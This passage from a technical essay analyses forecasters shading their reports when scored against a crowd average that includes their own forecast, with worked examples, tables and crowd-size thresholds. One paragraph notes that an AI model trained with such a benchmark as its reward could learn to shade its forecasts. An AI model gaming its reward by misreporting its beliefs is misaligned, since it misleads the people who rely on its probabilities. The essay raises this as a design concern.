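Extremising can correct both errors if the factor is right. *Linear extremising*, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines it, replaces the mean with

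mean + (d − 1)(mean − prior),

so d multiplies the mean's distance from the prior. In the coin example, a factor of 1.82 turns the honest mean of 60% into the correct 68.2%. The same factor turns the shaded mean into 67.3%, and the reader needs 1.91 instead.

A forecast's extremeness should be measured from the prior, which need not be 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%.

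In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden prove that extremising by a constant factor improves the worst-case performance of an average when each extra expert's evidence adds progressively less. With two experts, the guaranteed share of the possible improvement over the prior rises from 0.706 to 0.760. Their factor depends on the number of experts and approaches √3, or about 1.73, in large crowds. But they assume that experts report their true estimates, so applying such a factor to shaded reports will extremise too little. Fitting the factor to past results from the same contest also corrects for the usual amount of shading.

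### When other incentives push reports apart

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found signs of exaggeration in a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters in the United States. The forecasters reacted too little to public information and too much to their other information, as they would if they wanted to stand out. Internal Federal Reserve forecasts of the same variables, which have no outside audience, did not show this pattern.

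Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the forecasters' true beliefs are 20–80% less dispersed than their reports, and that strategic reporting makes the survey average 30–100% more precise. The average improves because the extra errors that private evidence adds to individual reports largely cancel out. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013) similarly concludes that exaggeration makes the crowd's average more accurate in contests that reward the closest forecast. Correcting exaggerated reports for shading would make the individual forecasts worse.

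People may also exaggerate because they care about a decision that depends on the crowd forecast, as in the investment group that Chambers and colleagues study. If two members believe 70% and 40%, they report 100% and 0% in equilibrium, and the group acts on 50%. If they believe 70% and 90%, they report 40% and 100%, and the group acts on 70%. For two people, the result is always the median of their beliefs and 50%. If they were instead scored against their mean, they would move their reports toward each other and the mean would not change.

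Chambers and colleagues also define *recursive invariance*, a property that a crowd forecast has if it stays the same when each person shades any fraction of the way toward it. A mean generally stays the same only if everyone shades by the same fraction. If the person at 70% shades to 60% while the person at 40% remains honest, the mean falls from 55% to 50%.

For yes-or-no questions with an odd number of people, a median has the property. But a self-inclusive median may have more than one equilibrium value. If three people believe 40%, 50% and 60%, the middle person scores zero for any report from 40% to 60%. The other two still do best by reporting honestly, so any value in that range can be the equilibrium crowd forecast.

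## When the distortion can be ignored

A self-inclusive benchmark distorts reports less as each forecaster's share of the crowd forecast falls, so an organiser with enough forecasters may decide to ignore the problem. The number needed depends on whether the organiser cares about how much reports change, how much forecasters gain from changing them, or how likely forecasters are to discover that gain from their results.

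### A shift of less than half a point

Under the Brier score with equal weights, the best shift is 1/(n + 1) of the gap between the forecaster's belief and the others' mean. The shift is below half a percentage point when n + 1 is more than twice the gap in percentage points. This takes at least 60 forecasters for a 30-point gap and at least 20 for a 10-point gap.

Rounding can remove a distortion of less than half a percentage point on sites that accept only whole percentages, as Sempere and Lawsen note the platforms run by Cultivate Labs do. The expected relative Brier score is a parabola centred on the best report, so the best whole number is the one nearest to that report. In a crowd of 60, someone who believes 70% when the others average 40% would ideally report 69.51%. If they can enter only whole numbers, their best choice is 70%, which matches their belief. When a belief falls between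 two whole numbers, the distortion can still change which one is best to report.

The log score can require a much larger crowd than the Brier score. If the forecaster's belief is 50% and the others average 2%, the Brier score needs 96 forecasters and the log score needs just over 1,200. A report of 49.5% has odds of 99/101, so by the odds condition it is the best report only if it multiplies the crowd's odds by 101/99. This would raise the crowd forecast from 2% to about 2.04%, which requires the report to have a weight of about 1/1,200. If an odds pool replaces the mean, the log score also needs 96 forecasters.

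Many real questions have smaller crowds than this. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* counted the forecasters on resolved yes-or-no questions a quarter of the way through each question's life. About 69% of the questions had 63 or fewer forecasters at that point, only 14% had more than 90, and none had more than 181. (The post gives the number of questions as 626, but its table adds up to 825.)

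### A gain too small to matter

The gain from shading is 1/(n² − 1) of the honest score. Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 for each full point of relative Brier score, and a forecaster answers 100 independent questions, putting the probability at 70% on each while the others average 40%.

| People in the crowd | Best shift (points) | Expected pay if honest | Standard deviation of that pay | Extra pay from shading |
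|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | $2,250 | $1,375 | $750 |
| 10 | 2.7 | $7,290 | $2,475 | $74 |
| 60 | 0.49 | $8,703 | $2,704 | $2.42 |
| 100 | 0.30 | $8,821 | $2,722 | $0.88 |

The standard deviation measures how much the pay varies by luck. On a single question, the relative score differs by 2(r − A) between the two outcomes, so its standard deviation is 2|r − A|√(p(1 − p)). Over 100 questions, the standard deviation is about twice the gain from shading in a crowd of two, and about 3,000 times the gain in a crowd of a hundred.

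Luck can hide much larger differences than these. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated a perfect forecaster and a less accurate one answering the same questions. Even with 100 questions, a real difference in skill could fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time.

But luck doesn't reduce the expected gain, so a patient forecaster might still want the $74. It is more useful to compare that gain with what they could earn by improving their forecasts. Someone whose belief is e away from the right probability loses e² in expected Brier score. Shading is therefore worth about as much as correcting an error of 2.7 percentage points in a crowd of ten, or 0.3 points in a crowd of a hundred. Few people can know their beliefs to within 0.3 points, so in the larger crowd almost any further research would be a better use of their time.

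### A gain too small to notice

Sempere and Lawsen describe three ways in which a flawed score can change forecasts. Forecasters may exploit it deliberately, they may learn bad habits by treating their scores as feedback, or those who already have such habits may rise to the top of the rankings. The last two depend on the scores forecasters actually receive, so they occur only if the advantage shows up over a realistic number of questions.

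A forecaster who shades every report can check, after each question resolves, what an honest report would have scored. In the two-person example, shading from 70% to 60% lowers the score by 0.0225 if the event happens and raises it by 0.0775 if it does not. Shading gains 0.0075 on average, but 70% of the time the forecaster will find that an honest report would have scored better.

In general, shifting the report by a distance d changes the relative score by an amount that differs by 2(1 − w)d between the two outcomes. The standard deviation of the change is therefore 2(1 − w)d√(p(1 − p)). Substituting the best shift, w|p − m|/(1 + w), and dividing by the expected gain leaves

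standard deviation/gain = 2√(p(1 − p))/(w|p − m|).

After N similar, independent questions, the standard error of the average gain is the standard deviation divided by √N. The expected gain equals two standard errors when N is four times the square of this ratio, so

questions needed = 16p(1 − p)/[w²(p − m)²].

If a forecaster believes 70%, the others are at 40%, and the forecaster's own weight in the average is 50%, they need about 150 questions just to have about an even chance of seeing an advantage of two standard errors from distorting their forecasts. They need about 3,700 questions at a weight of 10% and 370,000 at 1%. If the gap is 10 points instead of 30, with the same belief, they need nine times as many.

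These numbers are large for forecasting tournaments. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, the Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters after seasons of about nine months with over 100 questions each. At 100 questions a season, a forecaster with a weight of 10% would need 37 seasons.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster compares both strategies on the same questions. If they instead shade on some questions, report honestly on others and compare the average scores, all the luck in both sets of scores affects the comparison. At a weight of 10%, they would then need about 825,000 questions for each strategy.

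AI models can answer far more questions than people can. Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 7,076 questions, more than the 3,700 needed to notice the advantage from shading at a weight of 10%. Training that used a self-inclusive benchmark as its reward could therefore teach a model to shade its forecasts in cases where a human forecaster would never notice the advantage.

### Reading the rule instead of the results

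A forecaster who reads the scoring rule can work out the best report with a few lines of algebra and no data, then tell everyone else. The number of questions needed to find that report from data is therefore weak evidence about whether forecasters will shade deliberately.

But people often overlook their own influence on an average. In an experiment reported in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2007), pairs of students each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two thirds of the pair's average won a prize. Two thirds of the average is always below the midpoint between two different numbers, so the lower number always wins. A player can therefore see from the rule alone that zero can never lose, whatever the other person chooses.

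Only 13 of 132 students chose zero in the first round. After ten rounds, 73.5% of those who had seen their partner's numbers chose it, compared with 26.1% of those who had learned only whether they won and 25.0% of those who received no feedback. Most students who found the answer apparently did so by watching someone else, and a forecaster in a tournament may have nobody to watch. In Peker's experiment, however, people did respond to their influence on an average, so the response probably depends largely on how visible that influence is.

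No published experiment or platform study appears to have tested whether forecasters misreport their beliefs because the benchmark includes their own forecast. Witkowski and colleagues note that real contestants do misreport, but they are discussing contests that reward only the top places.

The closest platform data come from Rethink Priorities, which looked for signs that Metaculus users copy the crowd. The middle half of the forecasts on a question spanned 22.2 points on average when four people had answered and 20.9 points when 32 had. If people with equally varied beliefs had all shaded their forecasts in response to being scored against a mean that included them, that range would have widened by about 29% between four and 32 forecasters, because shading weakens as the crowd grows. But Metaculus described its points at the time as a proper score, so its users had no such incentive to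 shade, and the data can't show how people respond to one.

Nikos Bosse, a Metaculus employee, found that users seem to forecast closer to the crowd as they gain experience. Learning from other people or copying them would have the same effect, so this isn't evidence of shading either.

A direct test would need few participants when the crowd is small, because an experimenter can compare the reports themselves instead of waiting for a difference in scores. Suppose the experimenter gives people evidence that implies a belief of 70%, tells them that the others average 40%, and scores half of them against an average that includes their own forecast and half against one that excludes it. If reports vary with a standard deviation of 10 points within each group, the predicted difference between the groups' average reports equals two standard errors with 8 people per group for a crowd of two, 108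 for a crowd of ten, and about 9,000 for a crowd of a hundred.

### When a large headcount does not help

The thresholds above assume that every forecaster has the same weight and that the whole crowd is present from the start. When scores are averaged over time, each day's score depends on the crowd that day, and early crowds are small. In one example from Rethink Priorities, a question attracted 16 forecasters within a day of opening but took another four days to reach 32. Yes-or-no questions on Metaculus in 2019 and 2020 had a median of 75 forecasters in total. That is enough to pass the half-point test for a 30-point gap, but many of these questions would have failed it in their first days.

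If a few reports carry much of the weight, or many participants copy one source, the organiser should use the effective size of the crowd in these formulas. Bosse recomputed Metaculus's crowd forecast without each user in turn. More than 90% of the contributions changed the crowd's Brier score on a question by no more than 2%, but some people changed it by 5–10% even when there were over 100 forecasters. He attributes these larger changes mostly to jumps in the recency-weighted median. The results show that a count of participants can understate one person's influence, but they don't measure the incentive, because removing all of someone's forecasts is a much bigger change than shading one of them.

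Under the log score with a plain mean, a large headcount may also fail to help if the crowd is confident.

Adding questions does not reduce the distortion either, because the best shift on each question stays the same and the gains add up. More questions can, however, weaken the incentive to exaggerate in order to win a prize. Sempere and Lawsen found in simulations that the benefit of distorting a single forecast was much smaller once a tournament had about ten questions. But Monroe and colleagues show that even for prizes, having enough questions does not always make contestants honest, contrary to common belief.

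### Does honesty have to be exact?

Researchers disagree about whether approximate honesty is good enough. Johnstone, writing about betting pools, accepts it when the crowd is large, and Metaculus calls its tournament scoring "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. Lambert et al. and Witkowski et al. instead design rules under which honesty is exactly optimal.

"Approximately honest" also has more than one definition. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, note that the usual one requires only that forecasters gain little by misreporting. An organiser can meet it by making rewards depend less on the forecasts, for example by often choosing the winner at random, but this does nothing to keep reports close to beliefs. They use a stricter definition, under which any report more than a set distance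 from the forecaster's belief must be worse for the forecaster than some other report, whatever the other forecasters report.

A self-inclusive mean under the Brier score meets the stricter definition. The others' mean can be at most 100 points from the forecaster's belief, so the best shift is at most 100/(n + 1) points. In a crowd of a hundred, the best report is therefore within one point of the belief. The log score with an odds pool has nearly the same limit, 100/n points. The log score with a plain mean has no useful limit, because when all the others report 0%, the best report is close to 0% however large the crowd is.

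Whether the distortion can be ignored also depends on whether the organiser looks at the typical error or the worst one. Monroe and colleagues measure the first by the root-mean-square distance between reports and beliefs across all questions, and the second by the largest distance on any question. Suppose a forecaster in a crowd of a hundred agrees with the others on 99 questions, and on one more believes 50% when the others average 2%. Under the log score with a plain mean, they shade their report by 5 points on the one question where they disagree with the crowd. They are within half a point of honesty by the first measure, but 5 points away by the second.

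The best argument for accepting approximate honesty is that exact honesty can require many more events to identify a good forecaster. In the method that Witkowski and colleagues propose for contests with a single prize, forecasters earn points through a lottery on each event. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster competing with 99 people who are always wrong. She has a 2% chance of winning each point, and each of the others has a chance of about 1%, so one of the 99 can easily finish ahead by luck. They prove that, with n contestants, the number of events this method needs to pick a good forecaster grows in proportion to n log n, whereas an approximately honest method needs a number that grows only with log n. Going from a hundred contestants to ten thousand multiplies the first number by about 200 and roughly doubles the second.

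That argument is weak when an organiser pays people according to their scores, because no lottery is needed. Leaving the forecaster out of the benchmark makes honesty exactly optimal on every question without requiring more questions. It also spares forecasters from guessing what the others will report. Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge such guessing as a drawback of their approximate method, since people may spend time modelling their rivals instead of improving their forecasts.

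### What it costs to leave the forecaster out

The main drawback of leaving forecasters out of their own benchmarks is that everyone faces a slightly different one, so the organiser can't publish a single number for everyone to beat. The calculation is easy. For a plain mean, the benchmark without the forecaster is (nA − r)/(n − 1), and Bosse's analysis shows that an organiser can also recompute a recency-weighted median for every user.

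Personal benchmarks can also change the ranking. Suppose three people answer the same two questions, and both events happen.

| Forecaster | Reports | Total Brier loss | Relative score, shared mean | Relative score, leave-one-out mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50%, 70% | 0.340 | 0.075 | 0.116 |
| Ben | 70%, 48% | 0.360 | 0.055 | 0.170 |
| Cal | 10%, 90% | 0.820 | −0.405 | −0.492 |

Ana has the lower Brier loss, and she stays ahead of Ben when both are scored against the same mean. With leave-one-out benchmarks, Ben overtakes her, partly because his benchmark on the first question is 30% and hers is 40%. Some participants would reasonably consider this unfair.

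A shared benchmark avoids the problem only when everyone answers the same questions, and then there is little need for one, because ranking people by their Brier scores gives the same order. Shading doesn't improve a forecaster's expected lead over a rival in such a contest, because the shared benchmark cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the two-person example, reporting 60% instead of 70% reduces the expected lead from 0.09 to 0.08. Benchmarks are most useful when people choose different questions, but then a forecaster who shades can gain on rivals who didn't answer the same ones.

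An organiser who wants both honest reports and a consistent ranking can subtract the mean of everyone's scores from each forecaster's score. If everyone answers the same questions, this ranks forecasters in the same order as their Brier scores, whether or not the mean includes the forecaster's own score. However, the mean score is easier to beat than the crowd's forecast, so beating it doesn't show that a forecaster also beat the crowd's forecast.

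If the point of the contest is to beat the crowd forecast, the organiser can publish the full mean and still score each person against the mean of the others. These means differ by w times the distance between the forecaster's report and the others' mean. At a distance of 30 points, the difference is 0.3 points in a crowd of a hundred, which few participants would notice. In a crowd of two with reports of 40% and 70%, it is 15 points, and the organiser would have to explain why neither person is scored against the published mean of 55%. The explanation is worth giving because forecasters also gain most from shading their reports in small crowds.
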